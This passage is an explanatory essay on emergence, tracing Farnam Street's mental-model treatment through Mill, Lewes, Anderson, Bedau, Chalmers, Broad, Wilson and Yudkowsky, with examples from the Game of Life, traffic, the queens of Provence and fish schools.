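# Emergence as a mental model: wholes that behave unlike their parts

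## What does Farnam Street mean by emergence, and where did the idea come from?

In science and philosophy, emergence means that a system has properties or behaviour that its components lack on their own. A system is any set of components that interact, meaning that they affect one another. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, gives some simple examples. A lump of gold shines, but a single gold atom does not. Graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, yet both consist only of carbon atoms. Since the atoms are identical, the difference must come from how they interact.

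Farnam Street, a website about thinking and decision-making, took emergence from the sciences and presented it to general readers as a mental model. Its *Mental Models* opens by defining a mental model as "a simplified explanation of how something works". Like a map, it keeps the information that matters and drops the rest. The habit of collecting such models comes from the investor Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's long-time partner at Berkshire Hathaway. In a 1990s speech, quoted at length in an older Farnam Street guide that Thrive Global republished, Munger argued that facts are useless unless a "latticework" of theory connects them. He warned that people with only one or two models will distort reality to fit them, so they need many models from many disciplines. He thought 80 or 90 would cover about 90% of what a person needs.

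### The book and the website

Farnam Street turned its list of models into a book series, *The Great Mental Models*, which now has four volumes. Rhiannon Beaubien and Rosie Leizrowice wrote the third, *Systems and Mathematics*, which first came out in 2021, and Blinkist's *The Great Mental Models Volume 3 summary* still lists only them as authors. Portfolio, a Penguin imprint, issued a revised edition in October 2024, with Farnam Street's founder, Shane Parrish, as a co-author. In *The Great Mental Models, Volume 3*, Parrish, Beaubien and Leizrowice (2024) discuss more than 24 concepts. The book covers systems first and then mathematics, according to Farnam Street's *The Great Mental Models Volume 3*. Farnam Street's *The Great Mental Models* advertises reworked text throughout the series and a new conclusion for every model.

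Farnam Street groups emergence with its systems models, and it is easy to confuse with the models listed near it. On the website's current list it comes between critical mass and irreducibility. Critical mass is the amount of something at which a system tips into a new, self-sustaining state, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Irreducibility is the idea that some things lose what makes them work when somebody takes them apart. The older list also included chaos dynamics, the idea that small differences in starting conditions grow into enormous ones, which is why nobody can forecast the weather more than a few days out. These ideas often apply to the same systems, but not always. A diamond's hardness is emergent, because no carbon atom is hard, but it is easy to predict, unlike the behaviour of a chaotic system.

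Farnam Street has changed how it describes emergence, and perhaps what it means by it. The entry in its older list, which Thrive Global preserves, describes higher-level behaviour that comes from the interaction of lower-order components. According to the entry, the result is often more than adding up the components would give, and it "cannot be predicted from simply studying the component parts". This rules out prediction from the components taken singly, but the word "simply" leaves it unclear whether knowing how they interact would help. For example, someone who has studied how drivers respond to the brake lights in front of them may know quite a lot about traffic jams, even though studying one driver on an empty street would teach them little.

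The sentence about prediction is missing from the current entry. In that entry, Farnam Street writes that "nearly everything" is an emergent effect, including a table, a space shuttle and human beings, because each is made of ingredients that come together in a particular way to form something new. It explicitly says that using the model means acknowledging that emergent properties are possible, not predicting them. It therefore advises readers to "mix it up", learn new skills, meet new people and read new things.

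Farnam Street has moved its claim about unpredictability to the next entry, irreducibility, which now says that studying individual parts will not let anyone predict emergent properties. That entry used to be about minimum quantities. For example, several women cannot share a pregnancy to get a baby sooner, and a single part of a car is not a small car.

The older version makes a claim about the world that a counterexample could count against, while the current one is mostly encouragement. The current examples, such as the table, would also fit the old claim badly, because a carpenter knows before starting what four legs and a top will do. Under the current wording, newness is enough to make something emergent. That view has respectable support, since McKenzie also takes novelty as the defining feature and holds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient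 for it. But a description broad enough to fit tables, shuttles and people does little to help a reader decide which combinations are worth trying.

Farnam Street's *Emergence and Power*, an essay on a school of fish and four medieval sisters who all became queens, gives a narrower account. It borrows a distinction, about 180 years old, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* article. An effect is resultant if you can get it by adding or subtracting its causes, as an object's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts. It is emergent if you can't, because it differs in quality from its causes. By this definition, many things are not emergent, at least in some respects.

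### Mill and Lewes

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), asked when we can work out the joint effect of several causes from what each would do alone. We can in mechanics, where a body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. The same holds when causes cancel out. If a drain empties a reservoir as fast as a stream fills it, the level stays the same, which is still the sum of the two separate effects. Mill called the principle that a joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects the Composition of Causes.

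Mill contrasted mechanics with chemistry. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Mill thought that in such cases some of the laws the ingredients obeyed separately stop applying, and new ones, which he called heteropathic laws, replace them. A chemist therefore has to run an experiment to learn what a combination will do, whereas a student of mechanics can calculate it. He saw living bodies as an even stronger example. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and no knowledge of those would ever tell us that it can taste.

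Mill regarded the additive principle as the general rule, and he observed that even a chemical compound or an animal weighs exactly what its elements weigh. He thought chemists could not foresee the results of new combinations "in the present state of our knowledge", but he hoped they would find laws connecting a compound's properties with those of its elements, and so make their science deductive. He thought nobody would ever deduce the laws of life, however, from the laws of the ingredients alone. In one of his examples, a certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it and three times as much decomposes it. More of the same cause produces a different kind of effect, and no ratio connects the heat with the result.

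The word itself came a generation later. In *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage of his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), the writer George Henry Lewes divided effects much as Mill had. A resultant is a sum or difference of forces, each of which can still be traced in it. His example was a planet's orbit, which combines the planet's motion along its path with its pull towards the sun. The encyclopedia added the example of weight that Farnam Street quotes, though Mill had used weight to make the same point. An emergent arises when unlike things work together, and we cannot tell from its form what each contributed. Adding heat to heat gives a measurable quantity of heat, but adding heat to different substances makes one expand, another melt and a third crystallise.

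Mill thought that the laws themselves changed, but Lewes thought the difficulty lay mostly in our ability to follow the process. He insisted that water simply is its components in combination. We do not know the steps by which the gases become a liquid, and he thought it an illusion to fill that gap with a word such as "power". A mathematical formula might some day describe the process, but until then, he held, we must regard water as an emergent. Lewes concluded that every real effect is strictly speaking an emergent, because we never know all the factors behind a real event with complete accuracy. This is a precedent for Farnam Street's "nearly everything", although Farnam Street's reason is that almost everything consists of combined ingredients, rather than that we are ignorant of the details.

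Early in the twentieth century, a group of philosophers called the British emergentists developed these ideas into a picture of nature in layers, each with its own laws. Their best example came from chemistry. But from the late 1920s physicists used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, which provided something like Lewes's formula and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ended claims of emergence in chemistry. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, credits the later revival of the debate partly to Philip Anderson, a physicist who fully accepted quantum mechanics.

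### Anderson's argument

In *More Is Different*, a short article in *Science*, Philip Anderson (1972) fully accepted a claim that most opponents of reductionism deny, that all matter, including minds and bodies, obeys one set of fundamental laws, which physicists know well under ordinary conditions. But he attacked a conclusion many physicists drew from it, that only people who study the basic laws do fundamental work and everyone else applies the results. He had recently heard that a leader in materials science told a meeting on "fundamental problems" in the physics of solids and liquids that few or no such problems remained.

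Reductionism holds that scientists can reduce a phenomenon to simple laws, for example by showing that nothing in a crystal or a cell violates them. According to Anderson, people mistakenly assume that scientists can therefore also start from the laws and reconstruct the crystal or the cell. He called that assumption the constructionist hypothesis, and said that it breaks down over scale and complexity. Chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, and molecular biology obeys those of chemistry, but at each step up scientists need new concepts and generalisations, and finding these takes as much inspiration as finding the laws of the level below.

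Anderson's main example was ammonia, a molecule he had worked on as a student. It has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen carries a negative charge and the hydrogens a positive one, so the molecule ought to have a negative end and a positive end. This puzzled Anderson because his professor was teaching him that such a thing could not exist. In quantum mechanics, a stationary state, meaning one that does not change over time, must be as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. Those laws are the same whether the pyramid points up or down, so a pyramid that always points one way cannot be a stationary state.

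The nitrogen atom in ammonia slips through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side about 30 billion times a second, by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and each time it turns the pyramid inside out. The true stationary state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, so it has no negative end.

Anderson then moved to heavier and larger molecules. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy as ammonia and, by his figures, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and has never flipped at a measurable rate, though in theory it should flip. For sugar, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to ask how often the molecule flips. The sugar molecules that living things make all spiral the same way and never turn into their mirror images. Big enough crystals can also have a positive and a negative end, and reversing these without outside help would take too long even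 on the scale of the age of the universe.

The same laws govern every molecule in this series. The smallest molecules show the symmetry of those laws, but describing the largest ones requires ignoring that symmetry and speaking of left-handed and right-handed forms. Physicists call this broken symmetry. The laws also don't determine which hand a natural sugar will have. When chemists make sugar in a flask, they get equal amounts of both forms on average. Living matter produced the imbalance found in nature, and a calculation that began from the laws alone could not arrive at it.

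Anderson added a mathematical reason. Sharp changes of state, such as the onset of superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials), are exactly sharp only in an imaginary system with infinitely many particles. The shape of an atomic nucleus is also exact only in such a system. Ten particles whirling around each other do not strictly have the shape of a football, but physicists recognise the shape because the nucleus behaves somewhat like a large football-shaped body. To derive this behaviour from physical laws with a computer, he wrote, one would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite system.

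There is strong evidence that construction is hard. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. But they did eventually explain it with those same laws, so the case does not show that construction is impossible. Anderson wrote only that it is "all but impossible". He described the relation between a system and its parts as a one-way street, and he was enthusiastic about analysis, the direction that is open, praising the reduction of genetics to biochemistry.

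### Complex adaptive systems

Anderson's essay reached Farnam Street through *Think Twice*, a book on decisions by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin. Farnam Street's *Making Decisions in a Complex Adaptive System* quotes Mauboussin quoting Anderson, but its subject is people rather than molecules. A complex adaptive system is one whose components adjust their behaviour to one another. Mauboussin describes it in three parts. First, agents such as neurons, bees or investors differ from one another and follow rules that change over time. Second, their interactions create structure, and he calls this step emergence. Third, that structure behaves like a higher-level system with properties of its own.

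Farnam Street explains "adaptive" most clearly in *An Introduction to Complex Adaptive Systems*, which takes its main example from the complexity researchers John Miller and Scott Page. A car still drives without its passenger seats but not without its timing belt, because the engine's components depend on one another. This makes the engine complex but not adaptive, since a belt does not change its behavior in response to a pulley. When hundreds of cars share a road, however, their drivers do respond to each other. If a car catches fire at the roadside, the nearest drivers slow down to look, those behind them brake, and a jam forms. Other drivers see the jam on their phones and take the only alternative route, which jams as well. Later drivers must guess which road the others will avoid.

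Prediction fails here because the components react to forecasts, a reason that Mill, Lewes and Anderson don't give. Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a famous investor who predicts a crash may cause one if enough people sell on hearing it.

Mauboussin advises studying a system at its own level. In his view, anyone who wants to understand the stock market should study the market itself and treat individual investors' opinions as entertainment. He supports his caution about studying components in isolation with a good example from biology. Cells from a shrew and an elephant have the same metabolic rate in a dish, but inside the animals the shrew's cells have a much higher rate. Farnam Street applies the lesson to companies that hire a star from a competitor. It cites three Harvard professors who found that the star's performance plunges after the move and that the new team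 also works less well. Farnam Street allows that some of the star's decline may be a return to average after an unusually good run.

But Mauboussin also writes that looking for simple causes among the agents is useless when the effect belongs to the system. That goes further than Anderson, who thought that analysing a system into its parts was fruitful. The website's own example of a traffic jam also counts against Mauboussin, because its explanation is entirely about drivers: each one brakes because the one in front did. An observer would miss this by studying one driver alone, without the interactions. Mauboussin's last piece of advice, to use simulation, depends on including those interactions. A computer gives many agents their rules, lets them act on one another and shows what happens. The result may surprise the person who wrote the rules, even though the program contains only components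 and their interactions.

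## Does "emergent" mean unpredictable from the parts?

Somebody who says that you can't predict a traffic jam from its parts may mean one of three things:

- You can't predict it by studying drivers one at a time, each on an empty road.
- You can't predict it even if you know how all the drivers react to one another, unless you let them drive, on a road or in a simulation, and watch.
- You can't deduce it at all, however much you know about the drivers and however well you calculate.

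Farnam Street's wording mentions the parts but not their interactions, so it supports only the claim about drivers studied one at a time. That claim is true of traffic jams, but it is also true of so many other things that it hardly helps identify emergence. The philosopher David Chalmers (1990) pointed out in *Thoughts on emergence*, a post to an online discussion group, that file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that none of their parts has.

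### Surprise and simulation

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguished weak emergence from strong emergence. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce those truths from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He thought weak emergence helps physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because it shows how much richness simple laws can produce. Strong emergence, in his view, would mean that physics is incomplete and that nature has further fundamental laws.

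Whether behaviour is unexpected depends on the observer. A traffic engineer expects jams that baffle a new driver. Chalmers accepted this in 1990, writing that "Emergence is a psychological property" because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out. One of his examples was a computer system that overloads at around 35 users although nobody wrote the number 35 into its design. The physicist Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola dislike this dependence on the observer. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), they ask what happens if someone isn't surprised, or claims to have expected the behaviour all along.

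In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau proposed a test for emergence that does not depend on what anyone expects. It applies to systems made of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. For a planet circling a lone star, a formula gives the position in a thousand years without working through the years in between. A weakly emergent state has no such formula, so predicting further ahead takes more work. Bedau held that even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to simulate, though it would finish sooner.

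So Bedau's test depends on which derivations exist, not on whether anyone has found them or is surprised by the result, much as a number is prime whether or not anybody has checked. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, also argued that the complexity lies in the network of causes in nature. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some critics still object that a definition based on what one can derive can only be about knowledge. Even if they are right, Bedau's test, unlike Chalmers's, gives the same answer for every observer.

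### The Game of Life

Both philosophers illustrate weak emergence with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells change together at each step, or generation:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
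- Any other live cell dies, and any other dead cell stays dead.

Here is a pattern of five live cells called a glider, followed through four generations. A # marks a live cell.

```
Start      1          2          3          4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
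```

In the first generation, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three survive. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one below the middle of the bottom row, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. Each later generation also has two deaths and two births. After two generations the glider is a mirror image of its starting shape, and after four it regains its original shape, one cell further down and one further to the right.

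The rules contain nothing about movement, and few people who read them for the first time would expect a shape that travels. Chalmers therefore treats gliders as a clear case of weak emergence. But once you have worked through those four generations, you can predict that after 400 generations on an otherwise empty grid, the glider will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right. The glider's position is not weakly emergent by Bedau's test, because you can predict it without simulating the other 396 generations.

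The R-pentomino also has five live cells: three in a column, one to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders. After 100 generations, its debris includes five blocks, which are two-by-two squares that never change if nothing hits them. Fifty generations later there are only three. The pattern settles down after 1,103 generations, in a region of 51 by 109 cells, not counting the gliders that have left. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn this was to run the game. Confirming that the pattern has settled also takes some reasoning, to show that the remaining shapes will never change the overall picture again, but nobody knew which shapes those would be until they ran the game.

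It has been proved that there is no general shortcut for predicting whether a Life pattern will ever settle down. Some patterns, called glider guns, emit gliders forever, and others, called eaters, destroy them. Conway proved that these can work together as the logic gates of a computer, and that a big enough arrangement can run any program. This means we could build a pattern that runs a given program and settles down if and only if the program finishes. If we had a method for predicting whether any pattern settles down, we could use it to work out whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

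The proof is about starting patterns in general, so particular ones, such as the glider, can still have shortcuts. Bedau acknowledged that he knew of no proof that the R-pentomino has no shortcut. He thought the claim had strong empirical support, and he was probably right, but it remains a mathematical conjecture.

Bedau also showed that much about these systems can be predicted statistically. You usually can't tell whether a random scatter of live cells will soon produce a glider. In one of his runs a glider was forming by generation 26, and in another there was still none by generation 115. But you can estimate the probability by watching many random starts and counting how often gliders appear.

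Bedau's more lifelike example is a model by the physicist Norman Packard in which simulated creatures search a grid for resources and pass on their genes with random mutations. Bedau and a colleague let the mutation rate evolve too. They reasoned that evolution should find a rate high enough for the population to try new strategies but low enough to keep good ones. The rate settled somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When they scrambled every creature's genes at step 333,333, the rate rose and later fell back, as their reasoning implied. Bedau calls this behaviour weakly emergent because nobody can derive it from the creatures' rules without simulation, but he and his colleague predicted it by thinking about the whole population and drawing on earlier runs.

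Conway's Game of Life is not a case of strong emergence, even though it has no general shortcut for predicting later generations. Each generation follows from the one before, and a complete record of which cells were alive at which times would be enough to identify every glider.

### Broad and common salt

The British emergentists held a bolder view, which reached its most developed form in the work of the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. In *The mind and its place in nature*, Broad (1925) called a whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes with a different arrangement.

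*Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman, 2024) quotes a passage in which Broad applied this to common salt, a compound of sodium and chlorine. As far as anyone then knew, you could not deduce how salt behaves from everything about sodium alone and chlorine alone, even if you added what chemists knew of other compounds, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride. His claim is much stronger than Farnam Street's because he allowed the chemist to study how each element interacts with other things.

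Broad thought a law must connect salt's properties to its elements, because the same elements in the same proportions and arrangement always give the same result. He called it a trans-ordinal law, one that links two levels of nature, and believed such laws have no deeper explanation. If so, the sciences would form a hierarchy, with less unity than physicists hoped for.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad considered it an empirical question whether chemistry contained such laws, and the quantum theory of bonding soon answered it. In salt, a sodium atom holds its outermost electron loosely and a chlorine atom has room for one more. When the electron moves across, the atoms become oppositely charged, attract each other and stack into a crystal. The explanation uses laws that hold for electrons in every substance, and physicists did not have to learn them from salt. Broad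 had thought this kind of deduction impossible, so his example failed, although his definition could still fit something else.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor has raised a difficulty for the definition, which she calls the collapse problem. Sodium has the property of combining with chlorine to form a compound that dissolves in water. Anyone who knew everything about sodium would know this, and could deduce that salt dissolves. Nothing is ever strongly emergent if we count such properties as belonging to the parts, but we need a good reason to exclude them.

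Fritzman replies that the parts can combine in so many ways that describing every combination would take more information than the universe contains. Since nobody could physically carry out the deductions, he concludes that strong emergence is everywhere. But his argument makes strong emergence depend on the limits of storage and calculation, which brings it closer to Bedau's weak emergence than to what Broad meant, a gap in the laws of physics.

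### Is consciousness strongly emergent?

Broad treated sensory experience differently from salt. He thought that even a "mathematical archangel" who knew the whole structure of the physical world and could do any calculation could not predict what it is like to see blue.

Chalmers holds that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. By consciousness he means that there is something it feels like to be a system. He mentions two arguments for this view. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still could not deduce what it is like to experience red. It also seems coherent to suppose a world physically identical to ours with no consciousness in it. If both points are right, facts about consciousness do not follow from physical facts.

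Chalmers still believes that copying a person's brain state would copy their conscious state. But he thinks this is due to extra fundamental laws connecting the physical and the mental, which serve the same role as Broad's trans-ordinal laws. He sees no need for such laws elsewhere. He argues that a being that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

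Jessica Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, defends strong emergence but rejects both arguments for this example of it. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) replies that the colour-blind scientist does not have complete physical knowledge. If experiences are physical, as physicalists believe, there may be physical facts that one can learn only by having the experience. Wilson also thinks that we should decide what is possible by looking for the best overall explanation, and that it is far from clear that this method would show the world without consciousness to be possible.

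Chalmers takes our failure to deduce consciousness from facts about the brain as a sign of extra laws. But Wilson points out that people also fail to deduce the behaviour of artificial complex systems, where nobody suspects extra laws. The Game of Life supports her general point but doesn't settle the question about consciousness, because a complete record of Life's cells leaves nothing further to explain, while Chalmers claims that a complete record of the brain would still leave consciousness unexplained.

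### Kim's argument against downward causation

Many emergentists also believe in downward causation, the whole's influence on the behaviour of its own parts. In one sense this is ordinary, as when a traffic jam slows the drivers in it through the brake lights of the cars in front. But strong emergentists usually mean an influence that does not come from the parts at all. Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same papers, then about 25 years old, by the scientists Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, and he took this as a sign that no active research depended on the idea.

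The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument against it. Wilson reconstructs his argument as six premises that cannot all be true. Suppose you are thirsty and reach for a glass of water.

| Premise | Applied to thirst | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Your thirst depends on the state of your brain at that moment. | Substance dualists, who think that the mind is a separate substance |
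| Reality | The thirst and the brain state are both real. | Eliminativists, who think that there are no such mental states |
| Efficacy | The thirst makes things happen. | Epiphenomenalists, who think that it is a by-product with no effects |
| Distinctness | The thirst is not the same thing as the brain state. | Reductive physicalists, including Kim |
| Physical causal closure | Every physical effect has a purely physical cause. | Strong emergentists |
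| No overdetermination | Effects don't have two separate sufficient causes, except in cases like two rocks hitting a window at once. | Weak emergentists, in Wilson's sense |

Physical causal closure implies that something in your brain is enough to move your arm. Efficacy implies that your thirst moves it too, and distinctness implies that the thirst is different from the brain state. So the movement has two sufficient causes, and this would happen every time anyone acted on a mental state. It can't be a coincidence like the two rocks, because the thirst depends on the brain state. The same problem arises if thirst causes another mental state, such as a wish to drink, because that wish depends on a brain state that also has a physical cause.

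Kim solves this by saying that the thirst is the brain state. Wilson describes a way to keep them distinct without adding any new force. On this view, thirst has some of the brain state's causal powers and no others. If a slightly different pattern in your brain had made you thirsty, you would still have reached for the glass, so it makes sense to credit the thirst. The thirst and the brain state then both count as causes of the movement, but they share a single causal power. Wilson calls this weak emergence too, although she defines it by causal powers rather than by surprise or simulation.

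Wilson counts a feature as strongly emergent only if it has at least one causal power that the underlying physical state lacks. Accepting strong emergence therefore means rejecting physical causal closure, so physics alone would not always determine where your arm goes.

Carroll and Parola ask what this would involve. A brain contains electrons and other particles, and quantum field theory, the physicists' theory of particles and forces, predicts how any given state of them will change. If a strongly emergent mind moves any of those particles, some of the predictions must be wrong inside a brain. Strong emergentists should therefore say where the known laws fail and what should replace them. Carroll and Parola sketch the form that a replacement would take:

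*next state of an electron = effect of its own present state + effect of the particles it interacts with + σ × effect of the new large-scale thing*

Here σ is a switch that stays at zero when only a few particles are involved and turns on in special arrangements such as a brain. Physicists mostly test a few particles at a time, so their experiments could have missed its effect. Carroll and Parola accept that such a law is logically possible, but they see no reason in physics to expect one and many reasons to doubt it. A full theory would have to avoid runaway instabilities and obey the conservation laws, at least within experimental limits.

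Their demand does not apply to every form of strong emergence. If consciousness has no physical effects, all the electrons can go where quantum field theory predicts, and the facts about consciousness might still not be deducible from the physical facts. Chalmers leaves this possibility open. But it would mean that your thirst plays no part in causing you to reach for a glass of water, which most people find very hard to believe.

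Wilson wants emergent things to have effects, so she has to answer the demand. She argues that a strongly emergent power would leave equations such as "force equals mass times acceleration" intact and add another force to them. Physicists did something similar when they introduced a new fundamental interaction, the weak nuclear force, to account for certain nuclear decays that seemed to break the conservation laws. Because a nucleus is complex, Wilson concludes that forces that appear only at a certain level of complexity are scientifically acceptable, and that similar experiments could reveal others.

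This is a good answer to the charge of magic, because it makes strong emergence something that experiments could detect. It is less convincing as a precedent. The weak force also makes muons decay, and as far as physicists know a muon has no parts, so the force does not depend on complexity as Wilson needs it to. Physicists had also measured a discrepancy before they added the force, and nobody has measured one in a brain.

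Wilson currently finds little support for strong emergence in complex systems that don't involve minds, but she does defend free will as a case of it. She argues that choosing feels to us like a power quite unlike the lawful behaviour of particles, and that we may take such appearances at face value until we have a reason not to. Carroll and Parola would say that the success of quantum field theory is such a reason.

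## Does calling something emergent explain it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong, thinks people often believe they have explained something when they have only called it emergent. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he pointed out that a common definition of emergence, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything in the universe above the level of a quark, one of the particles inside protons and neutrons. Calling a market crash emergent therefore tells someone almost nothing about why it happened.

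Yudkowsky also complained that the label yields no predictions. Someone told that intelligence is emergent learns nothing about how any actual mind will behave, but feels as if they have learned something and stops asking. He called emergence "the junk food of curiosity" and put it in the same class as vitalism, the old theory that a special force animates living things.

He suggested two tests. In the first, you delete the word "emergent" and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. You learn no more from "a traffic jam is an emergent result of drivers braking" than from "a traffic jam is a result of drivers braking". In the second, you replace the word with "magical". "Traffic jams are emergent" and "traffic jams are magical" are both compatible with anything a jam might do.

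He objected to the noun "emergence" but accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. Chemistry, for example, emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, a testable theory. The traffic jam explanation, that each driver brakes because the one in front did, would also meet that condition. It implies that a jam moves slowly backwards along the road as cars join at the back and leave from the front, which an observer on a bridge can check.

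The complaint about breadth applies to Farnam Street, which counts nearly everything as emergent. An explanation of a space shuttle should show why its parts made a shuttle and not a table, and calling both emergent doesn't do that. But breadth alone doesn't make a word useless. "Physical" also covers nearly everything, yet it can still inform someone who believes in ghosts. Whether "emergent" is informative depends on what the listener would otherwise have thought.

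### The sisters of Provence

In its essay on the four sisters from Provence, Farnam Street claims that you can't point to the components of an emergent phenomenon and say they caused it, and that nobody could have predicted the sisters' power. It then draws on Nancy Goldstone's book *Four Queens* to explain how the daughters of a count without much money all became queens.

Marguerite married first, to Louis IX of France. His mother, Blanche of Castile, wanted friends near Toulouse, which was violating its treaty with France, because she knew France could not fight there and against England at once. She wanted a dowry of 10,000 silver marks, and accepted a pledge of land when the family couldn't pay. Henry III of England, tired of losing to France, then wanted a wife from the same family. He married Eleanor even though he was broke and Marguerite's dowry had taken what money there was. His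 brother Richard, the richest man in England, married Sanchia, whose connections helped him buy the title of King of Germany. Beatrice, the youngest, inherited Provence because her father had no sons. She married Louis's youngest brother, Charles, and their campaigns eventually won them Sicily.

So particular causes led to four sisters becoming queens. This looks like a miracle only if we treat their marriages as independent. Suppose a count's daughter had a one in twenty chance of becoming a queen. If the marriages were independent, the chance of all four sisters becoming queens would be one in 160,000. If the first sister's success raised each of the others' chances to one in three, it would be one in 540. These numbers are invented, but they show how much less surprising the outcome is once you know that one marriage affected the next.

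The sisters' joint influence has a good causal explanation of a similar kind. When the citizens of Asti, in northern Italy, were holding one of the queens' uncles, Henry and Eleanor stopped trade with the region and detained visiting merchants from Asti and Turin. Marguerite had Louis do the same, which led to hundreds of arrests. The sisters' mother closed the roads between Switzerland and Provence, and Sanchia persuaded Richard to send money for a rescue attempt. Asti let the uncle go. Farnam Street reasons that if Marguerite had been the only queen, the King of England would probably not have helped to rescue an ally of France.

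You could delete every mention of emergence from the essay without changing the story. At most, the word helps readers focus on how the marriages affected each other instead of searching for one exceptional sister. That is useful, but the story already makes it clear. Farnam Street also says that emergence does not come from organised control. This fits the marriages reasonably well but not the rescue, which the family organised.

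### Fish number 8 and fish number 63

Farnam Street makes the same claim about a school of fish. It argues that you can't explain the school's movement by pointing to fish number 8 and number 63, so you can only look at the school as a whole. But researchers have learned a great deal about schools by studying the individual fish.

The first well-known success came from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without plotting every bird's path by hand. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), he gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The birds flocked without a leader or any rule describing the flock's shape. Although Reynolds admitted that success was hard to measure objectively, many viewers immediately recognised a flock. The simulation is weak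 evidence that real birds follow these rules, but it shows that rules for individuals can be enough to produce a flock.

Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, used a similar model to find out what determines a group's shape. They simulated up to 100 animals in three dimensions. Every tenth of a second, roughly the time a fish takes to react, each animal checks three zones around itself. If it finds neighbours in the innermost zone, it turns away from them and ignores all other animals. Otherwise it lines up with neighbours in the middle zone and heads towards those in the outer zone, averaging the two directions if it finds animals in both. A small random error then shifts its course, and the model limits how fast it can turn.

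The researchers described the whole group with two numbers. Polarisation measures how well the animals line up. If *v* is an arrow of length one pointing where an animal is heading, then for *N* animals:

*polarisation = length of (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) ÷ N*

It equals 1 if all of them head the same way and 0 if half head north and half head south. The second number, which the researchers called angular momentum, is high when the animals circle the group's centre in the same direction. As the researchers changed the widths of the zones, the group switched sharply between four shapes:

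| Shape | Width of the middle (alignment) zone | Polarisation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Little or none | Low | Low |
| Ring circling an empty centre | Fairly small, with a wide outer zone | Low | High |
| Loose parallel group | Intermediate | High | Low |
| Tight parallel group | Large | Very high | Low |

Barracuda, jack and tuna do form rings. All four shapes are emergent, since no single fish can be a ring or a swarm, so you can't tell from the word "emergent" which shape to expect. You can tell from the model, which also makes a prediction that experiments can test: small changes in individuals should cause sudden changes in the group. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* reports that later experiments found such changes, for example when animals altered their speed.

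In the model, faster animals end up near the front of the group and more error-prone ones near the back, although none of them knows its position. Couzin and colleagues cite an earlier study of roach in which hungry fish were more often near the front than well-fed ones.

One of their results supports Farnam Street's advice to look at the whole. They started with a swarm and slowly widened the alignment zone. The swarm became a ring when the zone's outer edge was near 1.5 times the minimum distance that the animals keep from each other, and the ring became a parallel group beyond 2.5. When they narrowed the zone again, the group stayed parallel until about 1.5, then turned straight back into a swarm without forming a ring. With the outer edge at 2, animals with identical rules can therefore either circle or swim in parallel, depending on what the group did before. To predict the shape, you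 need to know the group's state as well as every animal's rules, although that state consists only of the animals' positions and headings.

The most direct test of the claim about numbers 8 and 63 appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2015. Sara Brin Rosenthal and colleagues filmed schools of about 150 golden shiners, a small freshwater fish. Occasionally one fish startles and darts away, and sometimes its neighbours follow, sending a wave of alarm across the school. The researchers tracked every fish by computer and worked out what each could see. They used this to reconstruct which fish respond to which. As soon as the first fish startled, they could predict how the wave would spread.

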